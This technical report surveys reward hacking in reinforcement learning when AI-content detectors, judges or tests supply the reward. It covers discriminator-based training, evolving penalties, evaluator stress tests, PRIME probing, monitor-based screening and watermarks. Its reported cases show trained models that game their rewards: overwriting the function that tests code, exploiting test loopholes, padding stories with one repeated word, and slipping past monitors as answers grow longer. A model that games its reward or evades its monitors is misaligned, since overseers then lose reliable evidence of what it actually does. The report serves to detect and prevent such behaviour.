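| Retrained PickScore | 22.78 |

Training with the retrained scorer led to almost the same PickScore as training with the fixed one, but human experts preferred the resulting images for quality in 70 percent of comparisons. The KL penalty removed most of the gain in PickScore. Retraining didn't remove all of PickScore's bias, though, and Mao and colleagues say image quality still tended to be worse than the original generator's.

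Replacing PickScore with DINOv2, a general vision model not trained on human preferences, gave better results. DINOv2 stayed frozen, and only a small classifier on top of it was trained to separate reference images from generated ones. The classifier scored both the whole image and randomly chosen patches, and it was updated ten times for every generator update. Experts preferred the resulting images to the original generator's on quality, aesthetics and match with the prompt, with a 72.4 percent win rate for aesthetics.

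Unlike VARL, this version deliberately keeps the discriminator well ahead of the policy. This may work because the classifier is small and can't change the features it uses, which limits how finely it can separate the two sets. Mao and colleagues don't test that explanation.

The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the experiment shows that a policy can move towards a chosen set of images, but not that it can learn to match photographs. It also suggests that the set can be small, because the generated images were as similar to the references with 200 references as with 1,000. However, similarity was measured with DINO features, which were also used in training.

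### Live music: when to update the discriminator

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes would come next. Earlier systems rewarded only for harmony learned to repeat a few safe chords, and one musician said of such a system, "It just keeps giving me the same two chords."

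To counter this, Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those of real songs. They rewarded the policy with −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence is real. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator after every fifth policy update. After that, they updated it only when its reward to the policy, averaged over the last three updates, exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. The discriminator therefore stayed frozen until it rated the policy's sequences as more likely real than generated. Over 1,000 policy updates, they updated the discriminator only 67 times, 27 of them after the first 200 policy updates.

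This schedule gives the policy a fixed target to learn from, then corrects the target once the policy has caught up. But the policy can exploit an error freely until the average reward crosses the threshold, so a rare trick could go uncorrected for some time.

The next table gives results on test melodies. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord being played, and variety is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the chord sequences.

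| Training | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| With the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Discriminator reward counted double | 0.456 | 26.3 |
| Discriminator also sees the melody | 0.467 | 23.5 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety. The gain was larger than the spread between repeated runs, and it also appeared when GRPO replaced the original training algorithm. The small gain in harmony is less certain.

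Showing the discriminator the melody as well as the chords made the results worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorised particular melody-chord pairs from the training songs. In Echo-N1, by contrast, a judge that couldn't see the conversation caused severe hacking. The results probably differ because the music system had separate rewards for how well the chords fit the melody, so its discriminator only had to judge whether the chords sounded natural. A developer whose quality scorer checks that an email answers the question could likewise try a discriminator that sees only the email, but without such a scorer this would repeat Echo-N1's mistake.

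The discriminator also failed to prevent one crude form of hacking. Without the full reward's penalties for silence, early stopping, excessive repetition and invalid output, the policy learned to produce sequences that broke the basic format for chords, even though no real song in the data does so. Simple rules for known faults are therefore still useful.

Twelve experienced musicians played with three versions of the system. They rated the version with the discriminator higher than an earlier reinforcement-learning system for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt. The earlier system had also trained on less data and without a bonus for randomness, so the discriminator may not explain the whole difference.

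### Human examples and disguised tricks

All these methods need examples of what the developer wants that also suit the prompts. If the human texts are restaurant reviews and the policy writes business email, the discriminator can separate them by topic and will reward emails that mention food. VARL avoids this by pairing every prompt with a human answer, which took more than 20,000 examples in each of the two tasks with human data. The human texts must also be free of AI writing, or the discriminator will learn to accept it. A developer who rents a commercial detector usually can't retrain it, so the discriminator has to be a separate model.

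Training the policy and the discriminator before the adversarial phase can also help. Ye, Dong and colleagues first trained both on GPT-5-Chat's replies. When they skipped this step for the discriminator, the policy's score on their main test fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary fine-tuning. Skipping it for the policy lowered the score to 49.7, probably because the discriminator could then too easily tell the policy's replies from GPT-5-Chat's.

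Retraining also can't correct an error that the discriminator can't learn to detect. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can settle into a stable state where reward hacking continues but is better disguised. D could then be close to 0.5 for every output, just as it would be if the policy's text matched human text perfectly. A discriminator at chance is therefore evidence of success only if a stronger detector or a careful reader can't find a difference either.

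### Dynalize: penalties written during the run

Another way to adapt the reward is to leave the scorer unchanged and add penalties for the tricks that appear. Dynalize, the method from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, does this with two language models. Every five steps, a large model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs with their scores and looks for undesirable habits among those that training is about to reinforce. It can add one new penalty each time, with a written description of the habit, if it finds examples in the answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every output against the current list, and the reward becomes

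score from the reward model − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

A penalty leaves the list when none of the outputs in a step trigger it.

The tests used two preference models, one for replies by a mental-health counsellor and one for short stories. An external benchmark measured quality in each case:

| Task and reward | Best score during the run | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
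| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With Dynalize, quality still fell after its peak, but by much less. Without it, about 60 percent of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither word is a fault in a single output, so a scorer that reads one text at a time has no basis for penalizing them. The large model can detect the repetition because it reads many outputs together.

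The same work tested whether one round of retraining would be enough. It used the discovered habits to build about 15,000 new training pairs, added them to the reward model's original 30,000 and started a new run. The policy hacked the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 78.5 percent for the old reward model and 78.6 percent for the new one, so it did not predict the hacking. Correcting a detector between runs would probably have the same weakness, because the next policy can learn to exploit whatever errors remain.

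Dynalize needs no human examples, and a developer can read the list of penalties and delete a bad one. But it can only penalise a habit after it has appeared, and only if the large model detects it and classifies it as undesirable. It is therefore poorly suited to pixel traces, which no reader can see. Nobody has yet reported using it with an AI-content detector as the main reward, though its formula does not depend on the kind of scorer.

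### Comparing whole sets of outputs

Rosmine (2026), in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, argues that ordinary fine-tuning fails to reproduce human style because it trains on one text at a time. Distribution Fine Tuning instead trains a model so that its outputs as a whole resemble a set of human texts. Rosmine keeps the algorithm secret but describes how to measure the result. The main measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a similarity k between two texts:

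MMD² = average k within the human set + average k within the model's set − 2 × average k between the sets.

Suppose people write in ten equally common styles, and k is 1 for two texts in the same style and 0 otherwise. Two random human texts share a style 10 percent of the time. A model that uses only one style scores 0.1 + 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.9, while a model that uses all ten equally scores 0.1 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0. The measure can therefore detect a model that writes everything in one style, even if each text would pass as human. In practice, k is computed from a language model's numerical representation of each text, so the measure misses any differences that the representation doesn't capture.

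With a 14-billion-parameter model, the new method achieved an MMD of 0.018, down from 0.037 for the best setting of ordinary fine-tuning. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, the model's texts beat human ones 40 percent of the time, up from about 25 percent. The improvement was small with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Pangram labelled a sample of 100 outputs entirely human.

The developer reported these results itself, and nobody else can repeat the training without the algorithm. About 8 percent of the model's outputs contained non-English characters, compared with 0.1 percent of the human texts, so a set of outputs can score well and still have faults that any reader would notice.

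Rosmine also tried TextGAIL, an adversarial method for text. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on outputs of 64 tokens but became unstable at 1,024, despite many modifications. VARL trained on stories of up to 2,048 tokens, but its discriminator was given short descriptions of them. Damani and colleagues say their engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

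## Noticing gaming, and the case for keeping a detector out of the reward

A policy can learn to game any detector in its reward, even one the developer retrains, so the developer needs measurements that are not used in training.

### Checks during a run

At regular intervals, the developer can save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and have it answer a fixed set of prompts that never appear in training. The reward detector and a held-out detector then both score the answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a similar comparison for rubric-based training, in which a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. A consistently lenient judge raises all its scores by a constant amount, so the sign of hacking is a widening gap between the two judges' scores.

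The same reasoning applies to detectors. If the held-out detector's human-likeness score stays 0.2 below the reward detector's throughout training, the two detectors are probably calibrated differently. If the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the reward detector. A held-out detector that initially rates every output as almost certainly AI-written is less useful, because its score may not change even when the writing becomes more natural.

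Outputs that one detector passes and the other flags are worth inspecting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a training method that drops the answers judges disagree on most, and notes that this could remove cases where a single judge correctly flagged a problem.

Readers should also compare answers from the starting model and the checkpoint without knowing which is which. The margin of error is about 10 points with 100 pairs and about 5 with 400, so a 55 percent win rate on 100 pairs could easily be chance. Between these comparisons, the developer can track quality with less effort by using a quality scorer from a different model family than the one in the reward. Simple counts take even less effort, such as the average length of the outputs or the share that open with the same five words. A jump in either doesn't prove gaming, but it can help the developer decide where to look.

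Reading the highest-scoring outputs also helps, because they are the most likely to contain tricks. In the three-kinds example at β = 0.1, about 2 percent of outputs are broken text. A developer who reads 50 random outputs has a 40 percent chance of seeing none of it. If the developer instead sorts 5,000 outputs by detector score, the top 50 will all be broken.

### What the patterns mean

Suppose the reward detector's human-likeness score has risen during the run. What this means depends on the other checks:

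| Held-out detectors | Blind readers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Also rise | Prefer the new outputs | The writing has improved |
| Stay flat | See no improvement | The policy exploits errors of the reward detector |
| Also rise | Prefer the old outputs | The detectors share an error, or the policy has copied a human habit that makes the text worse |
| Stay flat | Prefer the new outputs | The writing is better but still recognisable as AI-written |

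The last pattern is a success if the developer wants better writing, and increasing the weight λ to improve the detectors' scores could spoil it. If the total reward rises while the reward detector's score stays flat and readers see no improvement, the policy may be exploiting the quality scorer instead.

Rising scores from several held-out detectors are encouraging, but they don't prove that the answers are good. A dull or evasive answer can look human, and detectors can make the same mistake, as GPTZero and Pangram did with text from base models. Language-model judges have the same limitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks its policies with three judges from different companies and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Even so, it treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than as ground truth.

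A held-out detector also loses its independence if the developer keeps using its score to make choices. Suppose the developer repeats a run with 20 different settings and keeps the policy whose outputs the held-out detector scores as most human. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole policies instead of outputs, and it favours policies that happen to exploit the held-out detector's errors. The developer can reserve another detector and a new group of readers for a single final test.

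### A testbed with known biases

How often to run these checks depends on when gaming starts and how fast it spreads. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed to measure both in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO to follow instructions or answer health questions. The reward was a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as particular words, blessing phrases or praise for the answer itself.

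They recorded the score without the bonus separately, so they could estimate when hacking began. They set the start at the first step where both the gap between the scores with and without the bonus and the feature's share among high-scoring outputs passed set thresholds. To reduce the influence of any one threshold, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when good answers already contained the feature. In the runs that began hacking at steps 68 and 116, the feature had been about as common in good answers as in bad ones during the first 60 steps. In the runs that began at steps 460 and 478, the odds of finding it in a good answer had been about half the odds for a bad one. Training for quality probably makes the policy produce features of good answers more often, so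 it earns the bonus sooner. A detector that rewards short sentences might therefore be hacked earlier than one that rewards typos.

A run with no hacking in its first 300 steps could still develop it later. Once hacking began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs, so a developer who checks only every 100 steps could miss most of the change.

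The testbed also showed how a general quality test can miss the damage. After the policy was trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus, its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, went from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model scoring Arena-Hard gives higher scores for the habits the policy had learned. The independent quality scorer should therefore test the task the policy is being trained for.

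They also built an agent that looks for the onset of hacking in training logs without access to the clean scores. It compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about the trick, and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that read the outputs one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. An answer containing self-praise may look harmless alone, and the evidence of hacking is how common such answers have become. All six runs involved hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure the agent's false alarm rate.

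### Testing what a score depends on

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, look for gaming by changing an output and scoring it again. Their Evaluator Stress Test (EST) makes five versions with new formatting but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. It makes another five that paraphrase or condense the content but keep the format. If F is the average drop in the judge's score when the format changes, and C is the average drop when the content changes, the test computes

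G = F / (F + C).

Suppose a judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, and gives the reformatted versions 6 on average and the reworded versions 7.5. Then F is 2, C is 0.5 and G is 0.8. EST flags outputs with G above 0.6, because their scores depend mostly on format.

When rewording raises the score, G can exceed 1, which the paper says is its maximum. In one of the paper's own examples of gaming, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, which gives a G of about 1.6.

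The full monitoring system combines EST with a check of the model's reasoning and tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. Akter and colleagues tested it on Llama-3 models they trained on four tasks, with GPT-4 or a Llama model as the judge. They saved ten checkpoints per run, and people labelled 1,200 pairs of responses. For summaries judged by GPT-4, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the system raised the alarm at the fourth. Across all conditions, the median warning came three checkpoints before the model's win rate with human raters dropped below 50 percent.

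According to the paper's overall figures, 74.2 percent of the system's alarms were correct and it found 78.6 percent of the gamed outputs. Both figures are identical to those for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The averages across all eight are about 72 and 76 percent.

On its own, EST caught only 11 to 18 percent of tricks that don't depend on format, such as made-up citations. Tracking the correlation with human ratings caught 67 to 71 percent. Akter and colleagues say the system needs human labels only for its initial calibration, but updating that correlation requires new human ratings.

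When an alarm triggered a countermeasure, such as lowering the scores of flagged outputs by 20 percent or switching judges at random, the human win rate rose from 52.1 to 60.4 percent.

A developer could check whether a policy is gaming an AI-content detector by making a small edit to its output, such as correcting a typo or replacing one rare word, and scoring the text again. If removing a stray comma lowers the human-likeness score from 0.95 to 0.30, the policy has probably found a quirk in the detector. People or simple rules should make the edits, because a language model's paraphrases can add machine traces that lower the score for a different reason. Making the same kinds of edits to human-written texts would show how much the score normally changes.

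### Questions that predict hacking

Another method is to question the policy about its own reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to solve programming problems. The tests that determined the reward had three loopholes. One let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. A complete set of tests measured true success.

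At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the task. They asked the policy whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it could get past them. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4.

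The PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least a quarter of outputs at two consecutive evaluations, began about 40 steps later. The score also helped predict later hacking even when the current hacking rate was low. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5 percent, the rate 20 steps later was 5 percent if the PRIME score was low and 37 percent if it was high. Beigi and colleagues don't present the 0.35 threshold as a rule for other runs.

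It is unclear whether such questions would help when the reward includes a detector, since the PRIME experiments cover only coding with known loopholes. A coding model has to write an exploit into its program to use a loophole in a test, so it may also be able to describe the exploit. But a policy could drift towards a punctuation habit that raises its detector score without being able to name the habit.

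*SimHack* (2026) uses data from 325 runs on coding problems to try to predict, before training starts, when hacking will take hold. The starting model's hacking rate was not enough to predict this, because the timing also depended on the training recipe and chance. Sampling more outputs per prompt made hacking take hold earlier, and ordering the prompts from easy to hard made it worse. A developer who enlarges the GRPO groups to get a stronger learning signal should therefore expect to check the run more often.

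### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

In the PRIME experiment, the share of flawed tests that the policy passed rose to 0.86. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, so the last checkpoint would have been a much worse choice than one from near step 100, despite its high reward.

The peak also came before both warning signs, about 24 steps before the PRIME score passed 0.35 and about 64 steps before sustained hacking. In between, the policy increasingly wrote programs that passed the flawed tests but only partly solved the problem. A developer who waits for obvious tricks will therefore stop training too late, and even an early warning can't replace measuring quality directly.

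A reasonable rule is to stop training if an independent quality score falls at two evaluations in a row, or if the gap between the reward detector's scores and the held-out detectors' scores widens and the same trick keeps appearing among the top-scoring outputs. Requiring two signs together, as Wang and colleagues did, makes it less likely that one noisy measurement ends a good run.

The checkpoint to keep is the one that scores best on independent measures of quality, among those whose style has improved enough. If two are too close to tell apart, the earlier one is safer because training has had less time to reinforce tricks. Readers should then compare its responses with the starting model's on new prompts. If they don't prefer the checkpoint's responses, the run has not achieved its purpose, whatever its detector scores.

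After a run has gone wrong, fixing the reward and continuing from the latest checkpoint may leave the policy prone to hacking again. Beigi and colleagues tried this at step 180, when the policy was hacking about 40 percent of the time. Rewarding it with the complete tests cut hacking to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The PRIME score had hardly changed in the meantime.

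Partial fixes did worse. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the policy was exploiting the third in 49 to 61 percent of its outputs 60 steps later. It is therefore safer to correct the reward and restart from a checkpoint saved before the first signs of gaming.

### How training weakens the detector as evidence

Even a successful run makes the detector less informative about the policy's text. A detector is informative because human and machine texts usually get different scores, and a detector term in the reward trains the policy to remove that difference.

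Suppose a detector passes 99.9 percent of human essays and 5 percent of a model's essays. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person wrote the essay by about 20. If training raises the model's pass rate to 80 percent, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.25. If a teacher has 100 essays, 20 of them written by the model, the model wrote 1 of the 81 that pass before the training and 16 of the 96 that pass after it.

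A flag is still strong evidence that the model wrote an essay. The detector flags 20 percent of the model's essays but still only one human essay in 1,000, so if the two kinds are equally common, a flagged essay is 200 times as likely to come from the model as from a human. The teacher can still trust most flags but can no longer rely much on a pass, because the detector misses 80 percent of the model's essays.

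The developer loses evidence too. Switching to another detector may restore only part of it, since RealGen's scores also rose with detectors that were not part of its reward.

Detector companies can reduce this harm by retraining on the new model's outputs once they have samples. Other ways of making text less formulaic also weaken detectors, as Xu, Zhong and colleagues found with further training on ordinary web text. Keeping detectors out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that they will keep working, but it does avoid training the policy to find their mistakes.

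### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark could keep natural-sounding text identifiable, because it doesn't depend on style. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When a model can continue a sentence equally well with "overcast" or "grey", it normally picks one at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers see ordinary text, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

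In a simplified version, the key picks one of two equally likely words at each choice. A human text with 100 such choices would match the key about 50 times, and more than 65 matches would be very unlikely. A watermarked text would match all 100. With only five choices, about 3 percent of human texts would match all five, which is why watermarks don't work well on short texts.

This watermark acts only when the finished model chooses its words, so a developer can add it even to a model trained with a detector term in its reward. But if training has collapsed the policy into a few templates, it has few word choices left and the watermark will be weak. People who download a model's weights can also run it without the watermark.

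According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' ratings when part of Gemini's traffic carried a watermark, and raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Critics object that a watermark must make the writing worse because it influences word choice. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts.

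A watermark shows that Claude probably processed the text, not that Claude had the ideas. Claude's translation of a person's essay carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that text Claude proofread may carry it too, though Anthropic says a handful of corrections may be too few to register. A missing watermark proves little, because the text may come from another company's model or from someone who thoroughly rewrote Claude's answer.

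Teachers may not be able to check for it themselves, because Anthropic's detector is still in private preview. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists educational organisations among the groups that can apply for access, along with regulators, journalists and independent researchers.

Images can also carry a provenance record, signed information in the file about how the image was made. Taking a screenshot removes the record, while SynthID's image watermark is designed to survive screenshots and compression. OpenAI adopted both in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, but adoption across the industry is uneven. A developer who trains an image generator with a reward from a detector of pixel traces should add the watermark after generation, because training might remove a watermark the generator itself produced, along with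 the other traces.

### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers that serve the EU to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect them as artificial. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied immediately to systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026, while older systems had until 2 December. That grace period has now ended. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

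The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission. Signatories must generally mark files with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Providers may restrict the detector for text to verified experts because its results may be less reliable.

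A provider that trains with a detector term still has to mark its content, however natural the output sounds. But many emails and chat replies are shorter than 150 words, so watermarks may not cover the kind of text that developers most want to sound human.

### Using the detector outside the reward

The simplest alternative is to use the detector only for evaluation. The developer changes the style by other means, such as fine-tuning on good human writing or using a reward trained on expert edits, and then checks whether the detector's score has changed. The policy never learns from the detector's errors, so the score remains fairly good evidence. The drawback is that training gets no direct signal about which outputs sound human. If the other methods leave a habit in place, the developer can use the detector to notice a problem but not to correct it.

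A detector can also filter AI-written text out of a collection of human texts used for fine-tuning. It is better suited to this than to serving as a reward, because the developer needs to know whether a person wrote each text, which is what the detector estimates. The texts are also fixed, so training can't change them to fool the detector. If 10 percent of a collection is AI-written and the detector catches 80 percent of that, the share falls to about 2 percent. False positives still matter, because if the detector wrongly removes manuals and lists, a model fine-tuned on the remaining texts may get worse at writing them.

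Filtering the model's own outputs is riskier. In the three-kinds example, suppose the developer fine-tunes the starting model on outputs that the detector scores above 0.5. Only 0.1 percent of these outputs are broken text, and the rest are good natural prose. If the threshold is 0.9 instead, all the selected outputs are broken. A moderate threshold works like a cap on the detector term.

### Penalising or discarding flagged outputs

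A developer can also keep reinforcement learning but discard flagged outputs before each update, so that they don't directly influence it. This is called screening. Coding experiments suggest that it prevents reward hacking less well than penalising those outputs, although it sounds safer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the function that tested its answer. Without any countermeasure, the models hacked in 79 percent of cases. The researchers tried several monitors that flagged suspected hacks, and ran each setup three times. With a perfect monitor, penalties cut hacking to about zero, and screening cut it to 0.9 percent. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole.

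The difference between screening and penalties was larger when monitors were imperfect. Hacking rose above 20 percent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Screening left related behaviour alone, such as overwriting the test while also solving the problem, so that behaviour could persist. When a monitor discarded more than half of the outputs, the few hacks that got through strongly influenced the update.

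However, penalizing a correct, honest answer discourages whatever the model did well in it, whereas screening only leaves the answer unused. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening scored about 2.3 points higher on the programming problems than those trained with penalties. A language-model judge that was right only about half the time still caught most hacks, so using its verdicts as penalties gave some protection, but the models learned much less about programming.

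Neither method fully removed the risk of evasion. In runs where hacking broke out, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. In one of these runs, the answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long answers. With so few runs, this evidence is only suggestive.

These monitors checked for a specific fault, whereas an AI-content detector checks for machine authorship, which all of a policy's outputs share. If the detector flags nearly everything at the start, screening out flagged outputs leaves almost nothing to learn from, and under GRPO an equal penalty for every output has no effect. The experiments therefore support penalising recognisable faults, such as garbled text or a reply that ignores the question, more than they support penalising text that sounds like a machine wrote it. A developer with an accurate monitor for such a fault can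 put that monitor in the reward and keep the AI-content detector out of it.
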